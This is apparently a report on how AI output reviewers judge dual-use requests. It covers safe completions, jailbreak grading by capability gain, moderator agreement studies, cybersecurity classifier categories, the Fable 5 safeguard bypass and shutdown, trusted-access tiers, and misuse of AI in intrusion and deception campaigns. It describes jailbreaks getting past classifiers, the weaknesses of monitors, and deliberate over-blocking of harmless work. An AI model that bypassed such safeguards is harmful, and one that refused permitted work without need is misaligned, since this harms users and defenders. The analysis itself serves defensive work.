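| Prompt | Safety, controlled experiment | Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled experiment | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | About the same | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 points higher |

Safe completions were designed for dual-use prompts, and those were the prompts on which safety improved in the controlled experiment. GPT-5 was also safer than o3 on malicious prompts, which may be partly due to other differences between the two models. GPT-5's safe answers were more helpful than o3's for all three kinds of prompt.

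A model can become much more helpful on malicious prompts, as measured here, without giving malicious users anything they asked for. The scale gives a flat refusal 1, a refusal with safety advice 2, and useful alternatives 3, so adding advice or alternatives raises the score by a point or more. On malicious prompts about illicit activity, the model with safe-completion training was slightly less safe than its counterpart. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor, as one would expect if the model had learned to accept small violations in order to be more helpful.

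Their severity ratings support this. Unsafe answers from the safe-completion models were less often of moderate or high severity. The difference was clear on 620 prompts related to biological risk, where 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were of moderate or high severity, against 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled experiment on the same prompts, safety was equal and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

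The automated grader applied the same kind of policy that OpenAI had used in training, so a separate check by people was useful. Three to five reviewers who had not seen the policy compared answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. In the comparison of GPT-5 with o3, reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's safe, and found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56% of cases and o3's in 32%. The share of answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled experiment, which compared the first two models, and by half from o3 to GPT-5.

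This training leaves an output reviewer with fewer serious failures to catch but more borderline answers to judge. A reviewer that mainly distinguishes refusals from full compliance will do badly on an answer that declines in its first sentence and then offers two paragraphs of general guidance, because judging that answer requires reading the guidance.

### Why the baseline moves

The answer to the fifth question can change over time, as Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows. The example has three cases, two set in December 2021 and one today. In each, Anthropic measures the "capability gain" against the tools available at the time, such as scanners, public attack frameworks and other deployed models. In the present-day case the gain is zero, so the assessment ends there, no matter how easily the jailbreak works.

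Anthropic drew up these cases for a draft scale for grading jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed a scale that also includes capability gain, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) describes another of Anthropic's examples, a database attack taken from common tutorials. It also rates zero, and reviewers can tell this without timing anything, because the tutorials already contain what the model supplied.

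The baseline can move quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI also had strong abilities of this kind. Zhipu had released it for download without meaningful safeguards. An exploit far beyond the baseline in April was much closer to it by September, at least for an attacker able to run such a model.

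Defenders use the same tools as attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which discusses how companies set thresholds for dangerous cyber ability, notes that a capability that is advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice. Blocking it after that point mostly hurts defenders. Anthropic therefore wants Fable 5 to find and fix flaws that many widely available models can find, and to block only searches for flaws that other models would miss.

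Companies have also used the comparison to decide whether to release a whole model. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes training the downloadable gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then comparing it with other open and closed models. Even after this training, it performed worse than o3. Such a test estimates how much the model could add overall, but a reviewer still has to judge each output.

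A company that wants to relax a rule may be tempted to cite a competitor's weaker safeguards, and the competitor can then do the same. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that a severity scale run by the companies whose models it grades will have a credibility problem. The same problem arises when a company sets the baseline for what other models can already do. Anthropic had an interest in finding that weaker models could reproduce what Amazon researchers had reportedly got out of Fable 5, even if the finding was correct.

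A rule that relies on the baseline should name the tools used for the comparison and the date it was made, so that someone else can repeat it. The reviewer should also compare the output with what those tools actually produce, because a search engine can return many pages on a subject without returning the answer.

### When public information still helps

One objection to the baseline argument is that harmless answers can be combined to do harm. Suppose a user asks in separate conversations how a company formats its invoices, who approves its payments, and how to write a polite reminder of an overdue bill. Each answer is public or trivial, so a reviewer that compares each one with the baseline will pass them all, even though together they provide most of a targeted phishing message.

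The same problem arises within a single output. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report of a flaw, or by studying the patch that fixes it. Anyone can then get the necessary information, but not the finished exploit. Anthropic therefore blocks automatic exploit generation, although it allows much of the work of finding flaws. The right comparison is between the assembled output and what the person could assemble without the model. When the pieces are spread over several conversations, this comparison requires checking the account history.

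The other objection is that public information can still take work to use. "It's on the internet" can mean that a search brings up a correct and complete answer, or that the parts are scattered over forty pages, six of them wrong. Sorting these out takes training that a would-be attacker often lacks. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak rates lower for capability gain if it produces many outputs of which only some work, because the attacker still needs an expert to pick those out. By the same logic, an output that picks out what works, or explains why an attempt failed, adds something even if every fact in it is public.

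This second objection can rule out too much. Every good summary, including an encyclopaedia article on poisons, saves someone the work of collecting and correcting information. If that were enough to block an output, a reviewer would have to block most of what makes a chatbot useful. The amount and kind of work saved matter, and so does the severity of the worst use. The staff briefing on phishing saves an afternoon of reading, which a criminal could easily do without it. Saving a novice several months of failed attempts at making a dangerous pathogen would be more serious, even if every correction came from a published paper.

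The baseline argument survives both objections when the item is complete and well known, such as the Log4Shell flaw. But because of those objections, finding one related web page is not enough for a reviewer to call an output harmless.

### How consistently reviewers draw the line

Mahato's study tested how well AI systems apply this kind of distinction in biology. It measured changes in benchmark results rather than how much a person could do with the answers, although its title refers to "uplift". The hosted model could refuse a request at once or draft an answer for a separate reviewer, which could allow the draft, add a warning, remove parts of it, or refuse. Mahato measured how often the model or reviewer intervened on legitimate questions. The study also measured selectivity, which is how much more often they intervened on dual-use questions than on harmless ones about the same topic.

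Measuring the model and the reviewer separately changed the result. In one test, two of the six combinations of two new models and three reviewers met Mahato's criteria. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, which had refused all 47 dual-use prompts and 21 of the 47 harmless ones before any reviewer saw them. The model's selectivity alone was therefore (47 − 21)/47, or 55.3 percentage points. One reviewer added nothing to this, and the other lowered it by 4.3 points because Mahato counted the reviewer's malformed outputs against it. An audit of only the final decisions would have credited both reviewers with selectivity that came from the model.

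How often the system intervened on harmless questions also depended heavily on which questions were used. With the same two reviewers, it intervened on at most 3.7% of ordinary laboratory research tasks. On 104 new harmless questions, each paired with a harmful counterpart, it intervened on 29.8% with one reviewer and 40.4% with the other. Mahato had set a limit of 20%, so both reviewers failed. A follow-up with another provider's model never started because the model was unavailable.

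The clearest evidence on consistency comes from two AI moderators, Claude Haiku 4.5 (a small model) and Gemini 3.1 Pro, that judged the same answers. Both had the same instruction to choose the least restrictive action that would prevent "operationally enabling assistance". Both gave valid decisions on 1,664 answers. Gemini allowed 1,643 of them and refused 21. Claude warned, removed material or refused on 508 of the answers that Gemini allowed, and it refused 13 of the 21 that Gemini refused.

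Claude and Gemini agreed about whether to intervene for about 69% of the answers, barely more than chance would produce. Claude intervened on nearly a third of the answers and Gemini on just over 1%, and two moderators intervening at random at those rates would agree about 68% of the time. Almost all the agreement between Claude and Gemini came from answers that both let through.

Another of Mahato's results suggests that excess caution doesn't fully explain Claude's interventions. When Mahato ignored Claude's low-scoring interventions on answers drafted by Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude intervened on only 3.3% of legitimate questions in a held-out set, with a selectivity of 59.6 points. The Gemini moderator's selectivity on that model's answers was 2.5 points. So the moderators disagreed partly about where to set the threshold, and Claude's stronger objections followed the difference between harmless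 and dual-use prompts. But the benchmark labels describe the prompts, so they can't show which moderator was right about what an answer contained. Mahato also did this analysis after seeing the data, and in the later test the Claude moderator returned malformed decisions on more than 60% of the drafts it received.

Crude rules did worse than either. A reviewer that scored only the output, by features such as numbered steps and exact figures, intervened on 97.7% of legitimate questions. In a version that also scored the prompt, switching off the detection of numbered steps, which are common and mostly harmless in biology answers, changed 37.3% of the decisions.

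Mahato also tested whether AI models could recognize operational detail when nothing else changed. Each test used two versions of an answer, one with an extra placeholder sentence, such as an instruction to complete one unnamed action before another. When the models were asked to score all the criteria at once, they often gave both versions the same score. They did much better when asked whether one version had more, less or the same amount of a single named property.

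| Correct out of 480 judgements | All criteria scored at once | One question: more, less or the same |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 223 | 447 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 379 |
| o4-mini | 102 | 425 |

A second experiment with new answers and stricter rules found a smaller gain, from 53.3% to 71.7% across the three models. The placeholders contained no real biology, so spotting them is much easier than knowing which detail would matter in a laboratory.

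These results suggest that a reviewer working from a one-sentence test, even a sensible one, will do poorly. They don't show that a full rule with definitions and examples would do as badly, because Mahato's moderators didn't have one. They also suggest asking an AI reviewer the six questions one at a time, and asking for comparisons instead of scores. For phishing, the reviewer can say whether a new output is closer to being sendable than the staff briefing, and whether it leaves more work than the template. Two reviewers may still disagree about an output that falls between the briefing and the template, but the operator can then see which question they disagreed on and add that output to the rule as an example.

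## Checking outputs that could help a cyberattack

Cybersecurity is the hardest dual-use area to review because attackers and defenders share many tasks besides penetration testing. An administrator checking a company's network lists its machines and looks for outdated software, and so does an intruder. A working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, looks the same whether or not the server's owner asked for it, whereas a threatening message usually shows whom it threatens.

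Blocking everything an attacker could use would also take it away from defenders, as Stokel-Walker (2026) pointed out in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* when Claude Fable 5 went offline in June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* covers a programme that gives the company's strongest models to organisations securing important software. It describes the difficulty as building safeguards that are both strong and precise. Strong safeguards let few attackers through and precise ones stop few defenders, and it is easy to achieve either by giving up the other.

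### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic trains the classifiers around Fable 5 to distinguish four categories of cybersecurity use.

| Category | Examples | Reason for the placement | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; hiding from security software; removing stolen data; writing or spreading malware | Attackers gain far more than defenders | Block all |
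| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; raising privileges; developing exploits; security tests of industrial, telecom and payment systems; finding flaws that other models miss | Professionals do this daily, but it imitates an attack | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems; collecting public information; finding flaws that other tools can find; testing encryption protocols | Use tends towards defence | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
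| Benign | Secure coding; fixing known flaws; analysing logs; responding to incidents; training staff | Improves security with little chance of abuse | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The prohibited category includes some work that defenders do regularly. For example, a company may test whether its security software notices a disguised program or whether its network lets data out. Anthropic prohibits help with both because these techniques can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. The category therefore depends on how Anthropic weighs harm against benefit, and Anthropic says it may add or remove items.

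Small differences in the task can move an output across two or three categories. Taking malware apart to see how it works is benign, while debugging malware so that it runs properly is prohibited. Assessing the security of a power station's control system is high-risk dual use, and manipulating the physical process it controls is prohibited. To make these distinctions, a reviewer has to identify what the output would do if someone used it, rather than look only for a subject such as "malware" or "power station".

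The categories describe what Anthropic intends, but its classifiers don't always match them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for security professionals, warned in October 2026 that the classifiers on its generally available models might interrupt malware analysis, although the list for Fable 5 classes reverse engineering of malware as benign. An auditor who assumes the system follows the published list will therefore expect fewer blocks than users get.

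Anthropic also lists what these classifiers don't cover, including game cheats, tools that solve captchas, and fraud without malware. Fraud without malware needs its own rule. Some of these boundaries are unclear. Programs that steal information from a victim's computer are prohibited malware, but "wallet stealing", meaning theft of cryptocurrency, is out of scope. A program that steals the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet seems to fit both descriptions. A designer who divides cyber offences among several reviewers should test cases like this, because each reviewer may leave them to another.

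### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Anthropic aims to allow searches for flaws that other models can find because it shares the security community's long-standing view that responsibly publishing a flaw helps defenders more than attackers. A maintainer who receives a report can fix the software once for everyone who installs the update. The US government has similarly said that responsible disclosure of a new flaw is "clearly in the national interest" in the vast majority of cases.

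The argument is weaker for a flaw that only one model can find. Until someone repairs it, an attacker with access to that model knows about a weakness that defenders can't find with their own tools. Anthropic therefore tries to block searches for very complex flaws that usually only top experts would identify. How many flaws this covers will change as other models improve. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an unnamed security firm's report that one in six of the confirmed bugs Claude Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tested. Other models had found the rest, so blocking all of Mythos's searches would have withheld many findings that were available elsewhere.

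A live reviewer can't easily apply this distinction, because a bug report doesn't show whether another model could have written it, and running several models on the same code would take too long. The reviewer has to estimate from signs such as how many parts of the program the flaw involves. The operator can check those estimates later by giving a sample of the code to other models.

An exploit does more of an attacker's work than a bug report does. It can also help a defender show that a flaw is real or that a patch has fixed it. Anthropic still blocks exploit generation on Fable 5, so that the model doesn't turn a public report or a patch into an attack.

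Nor does an exploit have to work reliably to be worth blocking. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that AI agents change the economics of attack because they can try thousands of targets cheaply. If an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and then earns *g*, the expected profit from *n* attempts is

*n*(*pg* − *c*)

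The attack is profitable whenever the success rate *p* is greater than *c*/*g*, the cost per attempt divided by the gain per success. For example, if each attempt costs $2 and each success brings in $5,000, one success in 2,500 attempts covers the cost. An agent that tests each output automatically can also replace some of the expert judgement needed to find the ones that work. A reviewer should therefore give less weight to an output's unreliability when it is part of an automated attack.

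### The safety margin

Many requests fall near the boundary between these categories, so Anthropic also blocks some that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Blocking would otherwise start at ambiguous requests, such as a search for vulnerabilities that might be for defence or attack. The margin means that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and much of the low-risk dual-use category falls within it.

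The margin also limits what an attacker gains from a minor jailbreak. If a user disguises a request well enough to move the classifier's boundary slightly, a wide margin means they may only unlock a routine scan that the classifier was blocking out of caution. The same trick might produce something harmful if there were no margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets past the margin, but only for one behaviour. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back at the end of June, it considered all the jailbreaks reported by then to be minor, and no one had found a universal one.

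Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than at any earlier launch. It knew this would frustrate users, but accepted the false positives so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. The margin makes errors harder for an auditor to count, because blocking a harmless scan may be what the classifier's designer intended, while blocking a request to configure a firewall is probably a mistake. If auditors record deliberate margin blocks separately, they can see whether the classifier is inaccurate or the policy is too strict.

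### The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Three days later, the US government applied export controls to both models after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

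The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including defenders and anyone who might have misused the models.

Anthropic then compared the reported outputs with those of other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access to routine defensive work inside the safety margin, but not to any ability unique to Mythos.

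The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* gives a reason to take the bypass seriously. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 was too great a cyber risk to release publicly. If users can easily remove the safeguards that distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, Fable 5 may pose a national security risk large enough to prompt government intervention.

The two positions depend on different evidence. Anthropic's comparison shows that the outputs in the Amazon report added little to what an attacker could get elsewhere, but it can't show on its own what the same technique would have produced on a harder task. Testing that requires applying the technique to many tasks that only the strongest models can do. Anthropic's draft scale later included such a measure, called breadth, but assessors stop scoring before they reach it if the capability gain is zero. They can still raise the final level if,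 for example, the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other known ones. A reviewer who wants to close a case because the sample outputs are harmless should first check whether the technique also works on harmful requests.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In a few of the remaining cases, the model may give information too general to help an attacker. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

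The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't predict how the classifier will do against others. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for the increase. If Anthropic was right that many weaker models could produce the same outputs, blocking them prevented little harm directly, while the extra flags inconvenienced programmers. The stronger reason for the change is that the bypass might have led to something worse. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted after the return that questions remained about how to assess future jailbreaks.

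### Security researchers' complaints and Fable 5.2

Security professionals were already complaining about false alarms. One practitioner told SecurityBrief US that requests containing terms central to defensive work, such as "CVE" (the label for a publicly listed vulnerability) and "impact analysis", were frequently sent to the less capable Opus 4.8. This left security teams without the more capable model when they needed it most. The French article *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* also reports that simple code analysis set off filters, which researchers believed were reacting to keywords.

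These are individual reports, so they don't establish how often the classifiers were wrong, but the mistake they describe is plausible. Attackers and defenders use the same vocabulary, so a classifier trained on examples of attacks can learn to react to that vocabulary even if nobody gives it a list of forbidden words. A designer can test for this with pairs of outputs that use nearly the same terms for different purposes, such as a patch for a flaw and an exploit for it.

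Anthropic immediately answered that it had deliberately chosen a wide margin and would reduce false positives over time. There is now some evidence that it has. Pogorelec reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 across Anthropic's chat, coding and office products. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60%.

Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The fall in blocks doesn't prove this, because a weaker classifier would also block less. It also doesn't show how many of the remaining 40 are mistakes. To show both, Anthropic would have to report the classifier's detection rate on attacks and its false-positive rate on ordinary work. The main categories haven't changed much. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation and passes such requests to Opus 4.8.

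Later in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause is consistent with keeping Fable 5.2 available, because a missed output does more damage when it comes from a stronger model. A detection rate that is acceptable for one model may therefore be too low for its successor.

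### How verified professionals get more access

Both Anthropic and OpenAI let security professionals apply for weaker safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows how the same output can be right for one account and wrong for another. In its example, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw to check that a repair has worked. With default safeguards, the system flags the chat or the model offers a scanner and other defensive help instead. With trusted access, the model writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server. The user then asks to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for specialists, builds the test.

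OpenAI has since replaced those levels with two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced research and testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits or getting past authentication.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
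| GPT-5.6 Sol, default safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

At the time, Blue removed the checks around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the completion rate rose by only half a percentage point because the model's own training still led it to refuse nearly all these requests. OpenAI had to train a separate model to change that. An operator who loosens an output review for trusted users should therefore check whether the model itself will do the work. The test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with the ordinary defensive work it is meant for, or how many of the completed requests would have been legitimate in real use.

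The current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and checking whether flaws are real. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews applications for this tier with the US government. The table uses Anthropic's and OpenAI's help pages to compare the programmes as they stood around the beginning of December 2026.

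| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Defense Access only | Blue only, apart from exceptions |
| Newest models | Mythos 5.2 in every tier, with safeguards that depend on the tier | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol refuse less only with Red |
| Most specialised access | Specialized Access, for up to 25 users in an organisation | GPT-6 Cyber, which needs approval beyond Red |
| Switching it on | By role or workspace; automatic on smaller plans | Off by default; users or developers enable it for requests |
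| Serving customers | Separate approval for services run by staff and some defensive products | Not under Daybreak; a separate partner programme |
| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Approval doesn't include zero data retention |

Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. An in-house red team must document its company's security programme and its own experience, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI also verifies identity and requires legal attestations. It requires that a request have Daybreak enabled, which helps reviewers because an employee who asks an ordinary coding question doesn't need weaker safeguards.

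Both programmes keep some rules. In all tiers, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent. OpenAI requires users to stay within systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

Operators can also offer stronger models through a product, without trusting each user with direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes using Mythos inside Claude Security, which scans a company's code and suggests patches. The product limits the task, so the operator has fewer kinds of output to review than in an open chat.

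Security Point Break's *Anthropic Puts Mythos on a Leash* (2026) objects that these programmes let private AI companies decide who may use the next generation of cyber tools. It quotes Justin Beals, chief executive of the compliance company Strike Graph, who supports a controlled rollout but says that "opacity is not a security strategy". Anthropic's later help pages partly address this by listing the evidence applicants need and several grounds for refusal, such as a main business outside defence or a risk that a government could compel access. But Anthropic still has wide discretion. It says it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. An applicant can reapply after seven days, but this is not an independent appeal.

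### What a claim of authorisation tells the reviewer

Suppose a user says a client has hired them to test its online shop, and asks an AI agent to try a known exploit on the live site. OpenAI says wider access requires confidence about who the user is, which systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorised. The reviewer needs different evidence for each.

A verified account helps establish who the user is, but only if the person using the account is the one who passed the check. Both companies therefore require stronger login security for advanced access. Anthropic's Red Team tier also requires company-controlled devices and background checks.

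A command has to specify where to connect, so the reviewer can often read the target from the output and compare it with a list of systems that the operator or customer has approved. OpenAI recommends specifying which systems and actions are authorised and enforcing those limits through the agent's permissions. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, released in November 2026, introduces a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Permissions still matter because they can block a harmful command when that training fails.

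Permission is the hardest to establish, because it is an agreement between people outside the conversation. Proof that a user controls a server would not prove permission, since an intruder may control the server too. A signed document is better evidence, but someone has to check who signed it and which systems and dates it covers, which a classifier reading the output can't do. Anthropic approves a red team partly because the team confirms that it gets permission for every test, so the approval doesn't prove that the team has permission for any particular test.

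The reviewer can still use the claim to limit what the agent does. If the user says the client's shop is the target and the agent then tries to connect to a supplier's server, the reviewer can stop it because the action contradicts the claim, whether or not the contract existed. The reviewer should also give more weight to a stated harmful purpose than to a claim of permission, because a malicious user has good reason to invent permission and little reason to announce an attack. An unverified user's claim should not be enough to get the exploit for the live shop, but a verified tester may get it if the shop is on an approved list and the account's tier covers the work.

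### Harm spread over many steps

An AI agent can do harm without producing a single output that looks harmful. It might read a configuration file, log in to a database, compress the contents and copy them to another machine. An administrator making a backup needs the same steps. Zhuo and colleagues argue that output guardrails fail in such cases because they check prompts or responses individually, while attackers can spread the harm across a sequence of actions.

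In late 2025 Anthropic reported that suspected state-sponsored attackers had used its coding agent to attempt intrusions into roughly thirty organisations, with the model carrying out most of the operation on its own. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, cite this campaign as a reason for a method that considers the whole conversation. After each response, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at it, with a sentence explaining the assessment. The extra computation is small because the model has already processed the conversation.

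Self-assessment on Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse since June that other methods missed. This is good evidence that output review can do more than judge one response at a time.

However, the percentages measure agreement with a stronger AI classifier, so they leave out any attacks it missed and may include some it flagged wrongly. At a 1% false-positive rate, a million harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 flags, so the method is better suited to choosing conversations for further review than to blocking them automatically. A user who has convinced the model that an attack is authorised may also influence its assessment, which is a reason to keep a separate reviewer.

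Self-assessment after a response can also come too late if the agent has already acted. OpenAI therefore encourages Daybreak customers who use Codex, its coding agent, to turn on auto-review, which evaluates actions needing elevated permissions before the agent takes them. This could stop the agent from copying the database even if the earlier steps looked routine. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sequences of actions. None of these checks covers the whole attack if the user splits it across several accounts or different companies' models.

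Zhuo and colleagues also argue that a provider's controls don't reach attackers who run downloadable models themselves, and better review can't answer this objection. It has become more pressing as strong open models have spread since their paper appeared in February 2026. Controls on the best hosted models can still delay attackers who need those models, and the delay is useful if defenders get access first. For example, OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Together, the flaws could be used to get past one of V8's internal barriers. OpenAI reported them to Google, which fixed the high-severity flaw.

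Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to go further and develop offensive agents so they can predict criminals' attacks. Such an agent would have to produce the outputs that Fable 5's classifiers block. The researchers propose confining it to audited test networks and using what it learns to train other agents that can only defend.

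## Checking for impersonation and deception

Attackers often get into a network by deceiving someone who works there. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operator whose AI workflows registered web addresses, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The operator mostly just refined the instructions behind these workflows. The campaign targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

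A reviewer can test an exploit by running it, but can't test a message for deception that way. Whether a message deceives anyone depends on who receives it and what that person already believes, so the same words may be a fraud, a joke or an honest letter.

### Four kinds of deceptive output

Each kind of deceptive output resembles some legitimate work, and a reviewer who knows only the warning signs will block both.

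| Output | Signs in the output | Legitimate twin | What tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the name of a real person or institution | First-person statements with a real name, job title, logo or signature | Parody; ghostwriting | The audience can see the joke, or the named person will approve the text |
| False document or record | A real issuer's layout, with seals, registration numbers or signatures | A film prop; an exhibit in a novel | Nobody could present the prop as genuine |
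| Fraudulent message | Unexpected contact, strong emotion, then a request for money, passwords or secrecy | Security-awareness training; a real payment reminder | The training text isn't ready to send, and the real reminder comes from the actual creditor |
| Material for a covert influence campaign | Batches of comments in different voices; invented authors | Open advocacy | Real people or groups put their own names to it |

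One scam can involve several of these. OpenAI's February 2026 case studies, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describe scammers, very likely based in Cambodia, who offered to recover fraud victims' money. They impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They used ChatGPT to make attorney registration records and bar association membership cards, then asked victims for a 15% "service fee" to release money that didn't exist.

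OpenAI divides such scams into a "ping" (the first contact), a "zing" (a message that stirs up emotion) and a "sting" (the request for money). The sting is usually the easiest to recognise. The ping in this case was an advertisement for a law firm, and its wording didn't have to be suspicious. OpenAI's investigators exposed the firms by checking details outside the text. They found no sign that the firms had state bar licences, and the street addresses didn't appear to exist. A reviewer with a search tool could run the same checks on any output that advertises a regulated profession.

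Ghostwriting is hard to distinguish from impersonation because a press officer drafting a minister's speech and a forger both need text written in the minister's first person. The press officer, however, shows the draft to the minister before it becomes public. A reviewer can rarely confirm this, but the output may contain evidence. A blank left for the signature suggests that the minister will review the draft, while a finished letter with a copied signature and the user's own reply address suggests that the minister won't.

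Impersonators can misuse a person's name without inventing quotations. The International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel, listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, among its affiliates. None of them had heard of it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. The institute appears to have been at the centre of a Russian operation. A reviewer looking at a staff page or a list of endorsements therefore has to check the names even if the page contains no quotations.

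Advocacy and covert influence can produce nearly identical text. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts against American data centres while posing as Americans from various backgrounds. An American environmental group might ask for posts with the same arguments. The reviewer can check whether the output invents a speaker, such as a nurse in Ohio worried about her electricity bill, or leaves space for the group's members to add their own reasons and names.

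### Four questions for the reviewer

1. Is the person or body real? If so, the reviewer looks for evidence that they agreed. If not, the review continues, because an invented identity can also deceive. Articles on African news sites appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI, which traced some of the operation's articles to an account probably based in Russia, found no credible evidence that he exists. The operation stole nobody's name, but it gave readers a false reason to trust the author.
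2. Would a reasonable recipient be misled? The reviewer should imagine the people likely to receive the message. For the recovery scam, these were people who had already lost money and badly wanted it back, many of them elderly. A label counts only if it will still be there when they see the output, and a caption under a picture disappears as soon as someone reposts the picture alone.
3. What would the recipient do as a result? They might laugh, share a false story, give away a password or send their savings. The reviewer also considers what would happen to the person whose name the output uses.
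4. Does the output disclose that AI made it? This matters most for voices and realistic pictures, which people otherwise take as recordings of real events. It matters much less for a fraudulent email. A note that AI drafted the email doesn't help someone who then pays a fake lawyer.

The second and third answers matter most. If a reasonable recipient would be misled and serious harm would follow, the reviewer withholds the output, even if the name is invented or the output is labeled as AI-generated. If the recipient might be misled but little harm would follow, a visible label is often enough. The following three outputs show how the questions apply.

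| | Satirical speech | Bank notice | Cloned voice message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A real prime minister announces a tax on bad weather | An email in a real bank's name tells customers to confirm their passwords today | A daughter's voice asks her father for money after a car accident |
| Real person or body? | Yes, without permission | Yes, with no evidence of permission | Yes, with no evidence of permission |
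| Recipient misled? | No, the joke is obvious | Yes | Yes, especially in a panic |
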